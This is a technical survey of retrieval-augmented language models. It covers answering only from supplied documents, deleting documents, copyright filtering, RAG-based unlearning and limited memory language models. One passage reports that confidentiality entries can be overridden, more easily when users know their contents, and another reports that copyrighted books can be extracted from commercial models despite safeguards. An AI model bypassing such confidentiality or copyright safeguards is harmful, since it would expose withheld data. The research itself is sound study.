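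Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured needless abstention under a milder instruction in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, later retitled *UniKnow*. They first asked the model each question ten times without documents. They counted an answer as known if at least seven replies were correct and as unknown if none were, and they left out the cases in between. They then told the model that the documents might not help, and that it could reply "unanswerable" if they didn't help and it didn't know the answer itself.

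Llama 3 70B was allowed to answer from memory, but it abstained 43.3% of the time when the documents were useless and it had the answer in memory. This shows that abstention can depend more on the documents than on what the model has in memory, although the experiment didn't test document-only instructions. The same tendency would help an operator who wants the model to abstain when the archive contains nothing useful.

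### Missing documents and misleading ones

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each had to answer only from the supplied passages. In one condition, the passages supported the correct answer. In another, they looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. In a third, Setiawan replaced the correct name in one passage with a wrong one and put that passage among four that didn't contain an answer.

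When he also told the models to abstain if the passages weren't sufficient, they answered 1% or less of the questions whose evidence was missing. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%. They repeated the planted name in 63% of those answers and gave the correct one in only 3%.

The table shows the average share of questions the models answered. High is good in the last column and bad in the middle one.

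| Instruction or check | Answered with a false passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

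The methods in the last two rows need a second run without passages and apply only when the model is confident in its closed-book answer. They catch more false passages, but they discard many correct answers and bring the model's memory back into a system that was meant to exclude it.

Setiawan treats every answer to a false passage as a failure, which is reasonable if the aim is accuracy. An operator who wants to restrict the system to its documents might disagree, because the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages when it repeated the name planted in the altered one. The abstention rule often didn't prevent this because, as explained earlier, a false passage can still count as sufficient.

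### Following the documents is different from ignoring memory

Testing an instruction to use only the documents requires some questions where the documents contradict what the model knows and others where they don't contain an answer. The first kind isn't enough because a model may repeat a false document only because it supplied a stronger answer than the model's memory did. The same model may still answer from memory when the documents contain no answer.

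The Eastmere council could test its assistant by adding a notice that names an invented firm, Hollin, as the builder of the waterworks. If the assistant answers "Hollin", staff may conclude that it uses only the documents. But if they then remove every notice about the waterworks and ask again, it may answer "Dunmarrow", the name it remembers. The first test gave the assistant a name to copy, so it didn't show whether the instruction to use only the documents would stop it from answering from memory when they contained no answer.

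The evidence is mixed for documents that don't contain the answer. Setiawan's models averaged only 12.0% accuracy closed-book, so most of their abstentions are weak evidence that they suppressed what they remembered. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. It got 32.7% right closed-book, but answered none of those questions when the passages were useless and it was allowed to abstain. Without that permission, it answered only 3.0%. Every reply had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may have made abstaining easier.

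Larger models have followed such instructions less reliably. In *Sufficient Context*, described earlier, they often gave correct answers that the search results didn't support, despite being told to use only those results. The amount of text may also matter. When Wu and colleagues added more irrelevant documents, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models under the strict instruction fell by up to 60.1%, while Qwen2.5's barely fell. The correct reply was "I don't know", so the Llama models were answering when they shouldn't have. The results don't show how many of these answers came from memory and how many from the irrelevant text.

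Models don't always follow documents that contradict what they remember, either. Kim and colleagues found that when Llama 3 70B was confident of an answer and the document gave a different one, its most common error was to repeat the remembered answer. It rarely made this error when it didn't know the answer beforehand. A test with obscure facts could therefore make a model look more faithful to its documents than it would be on well-known facts.

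### Training a model to follow its documents

Developers can also train a model to rely on the text it receives. One method is to alter documents so that they contradict common knowledge, then reward the model for giving the altered answer. DisentQA (2023) trained models in this way to give two answers to each question, one from the document and one from memory. In principle, an operator could show users only the document's answer, though the model would still produce the remembered one.

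Kim and colleagues trained more recent models on 1,000 questions, each paired with four kinds of document: the original, a version with the answer replaced, an unrelated one, and one that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers before and after training. For the "before" figures, the models were given the instruction that allowed them to abstain. Training included questions from TriviaQA but none from HotpotQA.

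| Model | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 15.3% | 48.1% | 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 10.5% | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 22.5% | 20.7% | 29.1% |

Training reduced wrong answers in Llama and Mistral but increased them in Qwen. After training, Llama 3 8B also answered from memory much less often when a document contradicted that memory.

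This training conflicts with an operator's wish to restrict the system, because Kim and colleagues trained the model to answer from memory when it could and the document was useless. The trained model follows documents that contradict its memory but uses its memory when they don't contain the answer. An operator who wants to prevent the second behavior would have to train the model to abstain in those cases as well. Even then, the results might not carry over to other subjects. On question sets outside the training data, Llama 3 8B abstained more often on questions it could answer.

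### Changing how the model picks its words

Decoding is the step in which a program turns the model's probabilities into text. Context-aware decoding, a method that Kim and colleagues cite, favours the supplied documents at this step and leaves the weights unchanged. For each possible next word, the program calculates two probabilities, one with the document in the input and one without it. It then picks the word with the highest value of

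score = (probability with the document)^(1+α) / (probability without it)^α

where α sets how strongly the method favours the document. Words that the document makes more likely gain, and words that the model would have written anyway lose.

In the Eastmere test, with invented numbers and α = 1, suppose the model gives "Dunmarrow" a probability of 0.60 and "Hollin" 0.05 without the notice naming Hollin. With the notice, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, so ordinary decoding would still favour "Dunmarrow". The new scores are 0.50² / 0.60 ≈ 0.42 for "Dunmarrow" and 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.2 for "Hollin", which strongly favours the answer in the notice.

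Replacing the notice with a document about road repairs would barely change the probabilities. "Dunmarrow" might go from 0.60 to 0.58 and "unknown" from 0.08 to 0.10. Their scores would then be about 0.56 and 0.13, so the assistant would answer "Dunmarrow". The method amplifies the document's effect on the probabilities, and an irrelevant document has almost no effect.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this method, so their results don't show how much it would help the models above. *FinCutBench* (2026) mentions a decoding method for the date problem, FinCAD, which is meant to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes on financial forecasts. There may be no document with a competing answer for a forecast, so a fair test of such a method would compare its scores on events from before and after the model's real cutoff.

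## Does deleting a document from the datastore make the system forget it?

Deleting a document ensures only that the system can't retrieve that copy again. A current system can still hold the deleted information in its weights, in other documents, or in files made from the original. In an early RAG experiment, swapping the whole document collection changed most of the system's answers, which made it look as if the knowledge was all in the datastore. But the language model in that experiment was tiny by current standards.

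### The 2020 index swap

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They paired BART-large, a language model with 400 million parameters, with 21 million passages from the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia, and trained it to answer questions using these passages. Then they built a second index from the December 2016 edition. Without further training, they asked the model, with each index, about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between the two dates, using questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?".

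| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that replacing the documents is enough to update the system's knowledge. When the index and the question came from different years, the system got only about ten 2016 world leaders right with the 2018 index, and about three 2018 leaders right with the 2016 index.

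The swap is a weaker test of deletion than it looks, because the new index supplied a different name for each position. The model could copy that name without having forgotten the old one, as with the Hollin notice in the previous section. The 12% figure is also hard to interpret, since the 2018 Wikipedia still mentions former leaders.

Another result in the paper is closer to deletion. On Natural Questions, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, compared with about 44% overall. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers probably came from the model's weights and some from clues in the passages.

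One version of the system calculates the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum covers the best few passages z, p(z | x) is the weight that the search gives each passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model gives the answer after reading that passage. Deleting a document removes its passages from the sum, and the next ones in the ranking replace them. The answer survives if the model still gives it a high probability after reading the replacements.

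Suppose the search gives the Eastmere contract notice a weight of 0.7 and a road contract 0.3 (all these numbers are invented). The model gives "Dunmarrow" a probability of 0.9 after reading the notice. If it also learned the name in training, it might give 0.5 after reading the road contract, so the total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. After the council deletes the notice, only irrelevant passages remain and the total falls to 0.5, which may still be enough to produce the name. If the model didn't learn the name in training, it might give 0.01 after reading the road contract, and deletion lowers the total from about 0.63 to 0.01. Current systems usually put all the passages in a single input, so this calculation doesn't describe them exactly, but their answers depend on what the model learned in training in a similar way.

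Even BART-large had some facts in its weights. When Lewis and colleagues asked the system to write a quiz question about Hemingway, it relied on a particular document to start a novel's title but not to finish it. BART also completed "The Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises" without any documents.

Larger models store much more. The same paper lists a closed-book score of 34.5% on Natural Questions for T5-11B, which is about 27 times the size of BART-large. That score covers all the questions, while the 11.8% covers only those on which the search failed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Chandradevan and colleagues' deletion experiment show how much a current model can recall without the source documents.

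Repeating the index swap today might also give misleading results. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collects cases in which an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) names the former holder of a post by default, but names the newer holder when the question refers to time. The posts include heads of state, heads of government and company chief executives. The study kept only cases that fit this pattern, so it doesn't show how common they are. In these cases the weights contain both names, so the model can produce either one without an index.

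### Where the information persists

The information may have been in the pretraining text. If the contract notice was on the public web before the model's knowledge cutoff, deleting every copy the council owns won't change the weights. A publisher has the same problem if it blocks AI crawlers after an earlier crawl collected its articles. Only whoever trains the model can change the weights, by retraining without the text or by trying to remove its influence from the trained model. Limited memory language models, covered in the next section, are meant to avoid the problem by keeping facts out of the weights from the start.

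The operator may also have put the information in the model by fine-tuning it on the operator's documents. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, did this so that a model could still answer when its search failed. They used two technical books published in 2024, after the training cutoff of their base model, Mistral-7B. Another language model wrote thousands of question-and-answer pairs from the books, and they trained Mistral-7B on most of these pairs.

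They then sorted the remaining questions by whether the search had found any passage from the document the question was based on. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct. The model in the middle row never saw any passages, so its columns differ only in which questions they cover.

| Model | Book 1, source missed | Book 1, source found | Book 2, source missed | Book 2, source found |
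|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on the books, with search | 61.1% | 93.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the books, no search | 83.8% | 84.1% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new method, with search | 91.0% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 87.7% |

The fine-tuned model without search did about as well overall as the original model with search. It would still have answered most of the questions if the operator had deleted both books from the datastore. Bhushan and colleagues didn't delete anything, but the model gets much the same input when a search misses a document as when the document isn't in the index. Their figures may be higher than an ordinary fine-tuning project would produce, because they split the questions at random and some test questions probably resembled training questions.

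How much a model memorizes depends on what it reads during fine-tuning. In another run, every training question from chapters 4 and 5 of the first book came with a relevant passage, so the model could find the answer without remembering it. When the search later missed the source for those chapters, the model's answers contained 68.1% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 75.0% for a model that had trained both with and without relevant passages. An operator who expects to delete documents later could therefore reduce memorization by always including a relevant passage during fine-tuning, but these results don't suggest that this would prevent it entirely.

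Suppose a contractor fine-tuned the Eastmere assistant on the council's archive before the dispute with Dunmarrow. To find out whether the fine-tuning put Dunmarrow's name in the weights, the council can ask the original model and the fine-tuned one the same question with search off. If both answer "Dunmarrow", the name was already in the original model's weights. If only the fine-tuned model does, the council can go back to the original or repeat the fine-tuning without the notice.

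Other documents may contain the same information. The untrained model in the table got around 60% of the questions right without any passage from the source, although the books were too new for its training data. It could still read passages from an index of 34 technical papers by the same publisher. Those passages and its general knowledge were apparently enough for many questions, though the questions may also have been easy to guess. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write that deleting from a knowledge base is difficult partly because it is hard to find exactly the right entries, and because doing so takes a lot of resources when the base is large and keeps changing.

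The search index can itself be a copy of the document. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) describes the inverted index, a common structure that lists which documents contain each word and sometimes where in them the word appears. In the paper's example, the index for a document that reads "apple banana apple" records "apple" at positions 1 and 3 and "banana" at position 2, which is enough to rebuild the document. An operator who deletes a file but leaves its index entries may have kept nearly all of the text. Some indexes drop common words or shorten words to their stems, which would make the rebuilt version rougher.

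### When retrieved text becomes weights

A newer technique deliberately moves information from the datastore into weights to avoid the work of searching. Han, He and colleagues (2026) call their version ResMem in *From Lookups to Lessons*. It leaves the main language model unchanged and adds a second network of about 1.5 billion parameters, which they call a memory.

Before training the memory, a program goes through English Wikipedia and retrieves related passages for each stretch of text. The main model reads the passages followed by the text, and the program saves its 64 most probable predictions for each next token. The memory then learns to correct the main model's predictions when the main model reads the same text without the passages. When a user asks a question, the system searches nothing and calculates

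final score = (main model's score) + γ · (memory's correction)

for every possible next token, where γ sets the strength of the correction.

The memory improved F1 only slightly across five sets of questions, from 32.83% for the main model alone to 34.48%. In a separate count over 38,627 questions, adding the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong. So at present the memory is a minor route by which a deleted document could persist.

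Han and colleagues didn't test deletion, but the system doesn't use the documents when it answers, so removing one from the original collection can't affect the memory until someone retrains it. Deletion would also have to cover the files left over from training. For about one sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, these came to 27.0 GiB of saved predictions and 5.1 GiB of retrieved text and its index.

ResMem has one advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it never changes the main model, so setting γ to 0 restores that model exactly. An operator could discard the memory and train another on a cleaned collection, although this would require going through the collection again.

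### Adding entries that forbid an answer

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training material from a trained model. Ideally, the result should behave like a model trained only on the remaining material. Wang and colleagues describe this as practical only for very small models. Their alternative, RAG-based unlearning, leaves the weights unchanged and adds entries to the datastore that forbid the model to discuss a topic.

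Each entry contains a description of the topic, so that the search returns the entry when a user asks about it, and an instruction to keep the topic confidential. To make a model withhold a particular training text, Wang and colleagues use the text itself as the description. To make it withhold a whole topic, such as Harry Potter, they ask the model to describe the topic from several angles, five by default, and attach the instruction to each description. A second language model writes the instruction, and a program tests it and requests a new one if the target model still answers.

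The test covered 100 Wikipedia topics, with five questions on each. GPT-4o compared each model's replies before and after and judged whether the model had "forgotten" the topic. The success rate was 99.2% for GPT-4o, 99.5% for Gemini and 99.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model. Gradient ascent, which further trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, succeeded on 35.9% of the questions with Llama-2. Part of that gap arises because gradient ascent used only five written questions and answers per topic, and the test used different questions.

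Adding the entries also left Llama-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, at about 35%, while gradient ascent reduced it to between 26% and 29%. Adding entries for five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent.

Both the descriptions and the instruction in the entry matter. With only the descriptions, the search found the right entry 98.6% of the time, but the model withheld the topic just 5.2% of the time. With only the instruction, the search found the entry 19.4% of the time and the success rate was 22.5%. In a test with RAGFlow, a ready-made RAG system, the search found the right entry for 96.2% of the questions and the model withheld the topic for 95.3%.

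The main objection, which Wang and colleagues accept, is that this method hides knowledge without removing it. They write that the model "still retains related knowledge of the target data" and recommend using the method alongside other kinds of unlearning. The method also assumes that users can reach the model only through the retrieval system. If the council switches search off, or connects the same model to another service, the model can reveal the name again. Wang and colleagues found that the entries withstood most attempts to override them, but were much easier to override when the user knew what they contained.

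One of Wang and colleagues' measurements shows how easily a test can miss this. They estimated, from the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text, whether the model was trained on that text. The detection rate was 4.1% for the original model and 1.2–1.5% with the entries in place, compared with 1% for guessing. The weights were identical in both cases, so the drop can only reflect the text that the system added to the input, although Wang and colleagues read it as evidence that the entries suppress what the model memorized. Testing what the model has stored requires a closed-book run, as described in the first section.

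For a fact that the model didn't learn in training, such an entry can be worse than deletion. Suppose the Eastmere council replaces the contract notice with an entry that repeats the notice and adds an instruction to keep it secret. A model that learned nothing about Dunmarrow in training now receives the name every time someone asks about the waterworks, and only the instruction stops it from revealing the name. If the council had deleted the notice, the model would have had nothing to reveal. The council could write an entry that mentions the waterworks and their builder but leaves out the name, though Wang and colleagues didn't test entries of that kind.

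### Copyright: withholding the wording but not the facts

A copyright owner usually has a different aim from the Eastmere council. Copyright covers a text's wording, not its facts, so the owner of a news article can object if an assistant reproduces the article but not if the assistant reports what happened.

Some models have memorized long passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 14 open-weight models and 200 books. The amount memorized varied by model and by book, and no model had memorized all of its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that long parts of copyrighted books can also be extracted from four commercial models, despite companies' safeguards. If a library removes one of these books from its assistant's datastore, the model may still be able to recite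 parts of it.

This matters in court because copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing material. If the infringing copy is a file in a datastore, the operator can easily destroy it. If a court decided that the weights contained a copy, it could order the destruction of the model too. Because memorization varies so much between books, evidence about one book is of little use in judging another.

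In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared ways to stop a model from reproducing blocked texts. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, uses news articles and books. They tested memorization by fine-tuning a model on the blocked texts, and retrieval by putting blocked text in the input of a model that had not been fine-tuned on it. They measured how closely the output matched the blocked text, whether the model could still answer questions about the facts in that text, and how much each method slowed the model down.

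| Method | How it works | Can apply to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructs the model not to violate copyright | Memorized and retrieved text | Some reduction, but copying continues |
| MemFree | Rejects any next word that would complete a blocked sequence | Memorized and retrieved text | Some reduction, but copying continues |
| Top-k perturbation | Adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest next words | Memorized and retrieved text | Less copying, but a large loss of facts |
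| R-CAD | Lowers the score of words that the blocked text makes likely | Memorized text only | Effective, but slower, and may make the model less useful |
| Unlearning | Trains the model further to remove the blocked text | Memorized text only | Less copying, but a large loss of facts |

No method did well on every measure. Wei and colleagues simulated memorization by fine-tuning, and the methods may work differently on text that a model memorized during pretraining. The models and methods also date from 2024.

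R-CAD is the reverse of the context-aware decoding described in the previous section. For each possible next word, the program calculates

score = (ordinary probability)^(1+α) / (probability given the blocked text)^α

so words that the blocked text makes likely lose out, and a larger α makes the effect stronger. To do this, the program has to search a store of the blocked texts each time the model answers. MemFree also needs the blocked sequences for comparison. An operator using either method deletes the text from the datastore that the assistant reads and keeps it, or its sequences, in another one.

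Commercial products use similar filters. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code and hides close matches. Because such a filter checks the output, it catches copied text whether the text came from training or retrieval. Wei and colleagues argue that developers will need such measures even if they license their training data, because a licensed collection can contain copied material that nobody has noticed.

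A copyright filter that was perfect by this standard would be useless to the Eastmere council, because it would stop the assistant from reciting the contract notice but still let it state that Dunmarrow built the waterworks. Unlearning might suit the council better, if the council could get access to the weights, because it also destroys facts, which Wei and colleagues count as a flaw.

### Personal data and the right to be forgotten

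A person who wants their data removed faces the same problem as the council, because they care about the fact, not the wording. In 2014, the European Union's highest court ruled in the Google Spain case that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, now sets out this right to be forgotten. Vilella and Ruffo explain that a search engine usually complies by de-indexing, which removes a page from its results but leaves the page itself in place.

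Deletion can be incomplete in the same way in a RAG system. Suppose a resident of Eastmere asks the council to erase a home address that appears in an old planning objection. If the council removed the objection from the assistant's index but kept the file, the assistant would stop retrieving it. However, any other tool that searches the same files could still find it, and the address would return the next time the council rebuilt the index from those files. Deleting the file too avoids this, although, as with the contract notice, other records and summaries may also contain the address.

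RAG-based unlearning is a poor fit for a request to erase personal data. One example from Wang and colleagues is an entry containing a person's name, street address and email address, followed by an instruction to keep them secret. If the council answered the request with an entry like that, it would store the address again, in a place where the assistant reads it whenever someone asks about that person.

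Deletion probably works best for information that appeared only in private files. An address from such a file is unlikely to be in the pretraining text, so deleting the file and its copies may remove the address completely, provided nobody fine-tuned the model on the datastore. But a politician's career may be described in thousands of public documents from before the knowledge cutoff, so deleting the datastore's copies would do little to make the system forget it.

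The council can check whether the model itself has retained the address by asking for it with search off. The council should run this test before it deletes the last copy, because it needs the correct address to judge the answer.

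## Can a model be trained to keep its facts outside its weights?

Developers can train a small model to look up most specific facts in a database, so that deleting an entry removes most of the model's ability to state that fact. The main evidence comes from limited memory language models (LMLMs). After Raeesi and Roed deleted facts from one LMLM's database and turned off its lookups, it gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. But without a database, the same model correctly completed 38.5% of the statements in a different test, so the 0.11% probably understates how much its weights store.

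### How an LMLM learns to look facts up

Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of every token, including names and dates. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) excluded the facts from this training. They trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers discarded the markings that looked least reliable. They then trained a smaller model on the remaining examples and used it to mark the facts in the whole collection.

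Each marked fact has an entity, a relation and a value. A marked sentence looks roughly like this:

Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The marked facts also became the database, which has 54.6 million entries. During training, the model minimises

L(θ) = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after reading everything before it. The switch mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a looked-up value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. If mₜ were always 1, this would be the ordinary pretraining formula.

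In the example, mₜ is 0 for the date inside the parentheses, so training doesn't adjust the model to predict it. The date after the parentheses does count, but the model can copy it from the lookup. Training therefore rewards the model for writing a good query and copying the result, and does little to make it memorize the date.

At answer time, the model writes text until it produces the marker that opens a lookup. It then writes an entity and a relation, and a program searches the database for the closest match in meaning, so a query for "Date of Birth" can find an entry labelled "Birth Date". The program inserts that entry's value into the text and the model continues. The operator deletes a fact by removing its entry, without changing the weights.

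Training this way did little harm to the models' other abilities. On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8%, compared with 37.7% for a standard model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether leaving some facts in the weights would work better. They ranked the facts by how much harder they were for a standard model to predict than for an LMLM, then trained models that looked up only a top-ranked share of them. Factual accuracy rose as that share grew, and was highest when the models looked up all the marked facts.

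### How much is left when the database is off?

Zhao and colleagues tested the 382-million-parameter model on two kinds of task, with and without its database. FactScore, the biography test described earlier, measures the share of claims that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model finishes short statements.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
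| LMLM, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The LMLM's FactScore with its database was close to that of Llama2-7B (34.0%), a model about 18 times larger, but without the database it fell below the standard model's.

The LMLM's fall from 58.1% to 38.5% on T-REx shows how much it relies on its database. The comparison with the standard model is better evidence of how many facts the training kept out of the weights, because both models were trained on the same Wikipedia text. Without its database, the LMLM scored about three quarters as high as the standard model.

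Some of that 38.5% probably comes from guessing. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), gives the example "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", which the model should complete with "actor". A model that has stored nothing about Sahni could still guess a common occupation. The scoring is also lenient, since the correct word only has to appear among the first five words the model writes.

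The rest probably comes from facts that got into the weights. If the marking model missed a mention of a fact, the standard formula applied to that mention, and the marking model has fifty chances to miss a mention of a fact that appears in fifty articles. Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights.

FactScore is less informative about memory, because small standard models store so few facts that they write poor biographies anyway, and a low score therefore cannot show that an LMLM stored less. In the earlier version, which gives results for four model sizes, two of the four LMLMs scored slightly higher than their standard counterparts with the database off (14.9% against 10.7%, and 11.3% against 10.1%).

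### Forgetting invented authors

TOFU is a test of unlearning built on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher trains a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget some of them. A statistical test compares the result with a "retain model", which was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the two models.

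In the version of the test where the model has to forget 5% of the data, or ten authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted those authors' entries from the database and did no further training. The p-value rose above 0.05, and the model did as well as before on questions about the other authors, real authors and world facts. Negative preference optimization, a leading method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, made the model worse at questions it was supposed to keep answering.

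For this test, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, rather than one that had learned to look facts up from the start. They taught it the lookup format on some marked Wikipedia text, then trained it on the marked TOFU answers. During that training, the model's error in predicting the looked-up values stayed high, whereas it fell quickly under ordinary fine-tuning.

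This result matters for operators who fine-tune a model on their own files. As the previous section described, Bhushan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can put whole books into the weights. If the Eastmere council's contractor had fine-tuned the assistant with lookups and left the looked-up values out of the loss, "Dunmarrow" might have stayed only in the database, where the council could delete it. But the contractor would have had to mark every mention of the name, and any fact the original model had already learned would have stayed in its weights.

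TOFU is an easy setting for this method because no model could have learned about the invented authors beforehand, and because GPT-4o annotated all 4,000 answers, which made the database almost certain to cover the facts. Zhao and colleagues calculate the LMLM's probabilities on different tokens, so they warn that some of the underlying scores are not directly comparable between methods.

### Looking facts up without writing a query

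A query made of an entity and a relation works better for birth dates than for facts that need more context. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the written query with a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state when it opens a lookup. The database pairs short pieces of text with vectors, and the program inserts the text whose vector is closest to the query vector.

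To train the search, a second model writes a question for each marked fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?". Let f be the vector that the main model produces at the start of the fact and q the vector it produces for the question. Training reduces

−log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ]

where the sum covers every question in the same batch of training text and τ is a constant. The value falls when f is closer to its own question than to the others. Feldman and colleagues average this with the same calculation in the opposite direction, multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the text-prediction loss, which again leaves out the tokens of the looked-up facts.

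They then run the trained model over the text and store one entry for each place where a marked fact occurs. The Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of educational web pages brings it to about 2.2 billion. The entries are readable and lead back to their source documents, which helps an operator find them. But if ten articles mention who built the waterworks, the operator may have to delete ten entries.

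Feldman and colleagues also tested the models without the database by making it practically impossible for them to produce the markers that open a lookup. The table shows results for the 360-million-parameter models. TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of factual questions, like SimpleQA. The PopQA questions used here are only about obscure subjects.

| Training text and model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
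|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: standard | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0.3% | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| Wikipedia: Co-LMLM, database on | 31.4% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| Wikipedia: Co-LMLM, database off | 6.0% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 27.4% | 18.7% |
| Web and Wikipedia: standard | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 11.9% |
| Web and Wikipedia: Co-LMLM, database on | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Web and Wikipedia: Co-LMLM, database off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

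Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a public leaderboard. The comparison favors Co-LMLM because SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model has in its weights, and Co-LMLM looked the answers up in a database. With the database off, it got about 0.5% of the questions right.

### What PopQA and T-REx can each show

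On PopQA, the Wikipedia-trained model scored 13.5% without its database, close to the standard model's 16.2%, probably because neither model had stored many of the facts tested. The questions concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and a standard model with 135 million parameters scored almost as well, at 15.2%. A model can also pick up points by naming a common occupation or country, because an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the first 100 characters. PopQA is good evidence that the database supplies facts the model doesn't have, but it is a poor test of whether the training stopped the model from storing facts.

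T-REx is more useful for that purpose, because the standard model had clearly learned something from the same text. Co-LMLM scored 27.4% without its database, against 46.3% for the standard model. With the database, it scored 47.4%, so on this test the database did little more than make up for what the training had kept out. The models trained on web text showed a similar gap on TriviaQA, where Co-LMLM without its database scored 9.2% and the standard model scored 18.6%.

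A model may also score low with the database off because it fails to write facts that its weights do contain. During training, Co-LMLM saw marked facts only after it had opened a lookup, so when researchers block the lookup, it has to continue the sentence in a way that it rarely practised. The constrained-decoding tests by El Hamdani and colleagues, described earlier, found such hidden knowledge in ordinary models. Feldman and colleagues conclude that their method shifts factual knowledge from the weights to the database. Their results support this for many facts, though a test that offered the model a list of candidate answers would give stronger evidence.

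Even without its database, Co-LMLM did better than the standard model on FactScore, which is hard to explain in terms of memory. It may have written vaguer biographies, with fewer specific claims to get wrong.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the TOFU test with a Co-LMLM that had learned from the start of pretraining to look facts up. As before, deleting the entries produced a p-value above 0.05 without reducing performance on the other questions.

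### Auditing a deletion fact by fact

TOFU reduces the result of a deletion to a few averages. When a deleted answer survives, those averages don't show whether it came from the weights or from another database entry. Raeesi and Roed's audit, published in July 2026, examined each fact separately. They used the 382-million-parameter LMLM from Zhao and colleagues' work and asked about each fact under the three conditions outlined in the first section:

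- FULL: the entry is in the database and lookups are on.
- DEL-ON: the entry is gone and lookups are on.
- DEL-OFF: the entry is gone and lookups are off.

A fact f consists of a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as United States, Capital, and Washington, D.C. Let Y(f, c) be the model's answer under condition c. Raeesi and Roed define parametric leakage as

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise,

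and retrieval-mediated correctness as

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

So L records answers that the model gives without lookups, and R records answers that it gives only with them. Averaged over all the facts, the share of correct answers after deletion is

(average of L) + (average of R) − (share correct only when lookups are off).

The last term never exceeded 0.7% in any version of the database, so L and R together account for nearly all the surviving answers.

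Each deletion removed the entry for the fact and every entry that stated it under another name for the subject or relation. Raeesi and Roed did this on 13 databases. One came from the released LMLM, and they built the other 12, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. They tested each of the 2,038 deletions with the six forms of question mentioned earlier, which gave 12,228 comparisons of DEL-ON with DEL-OFF.

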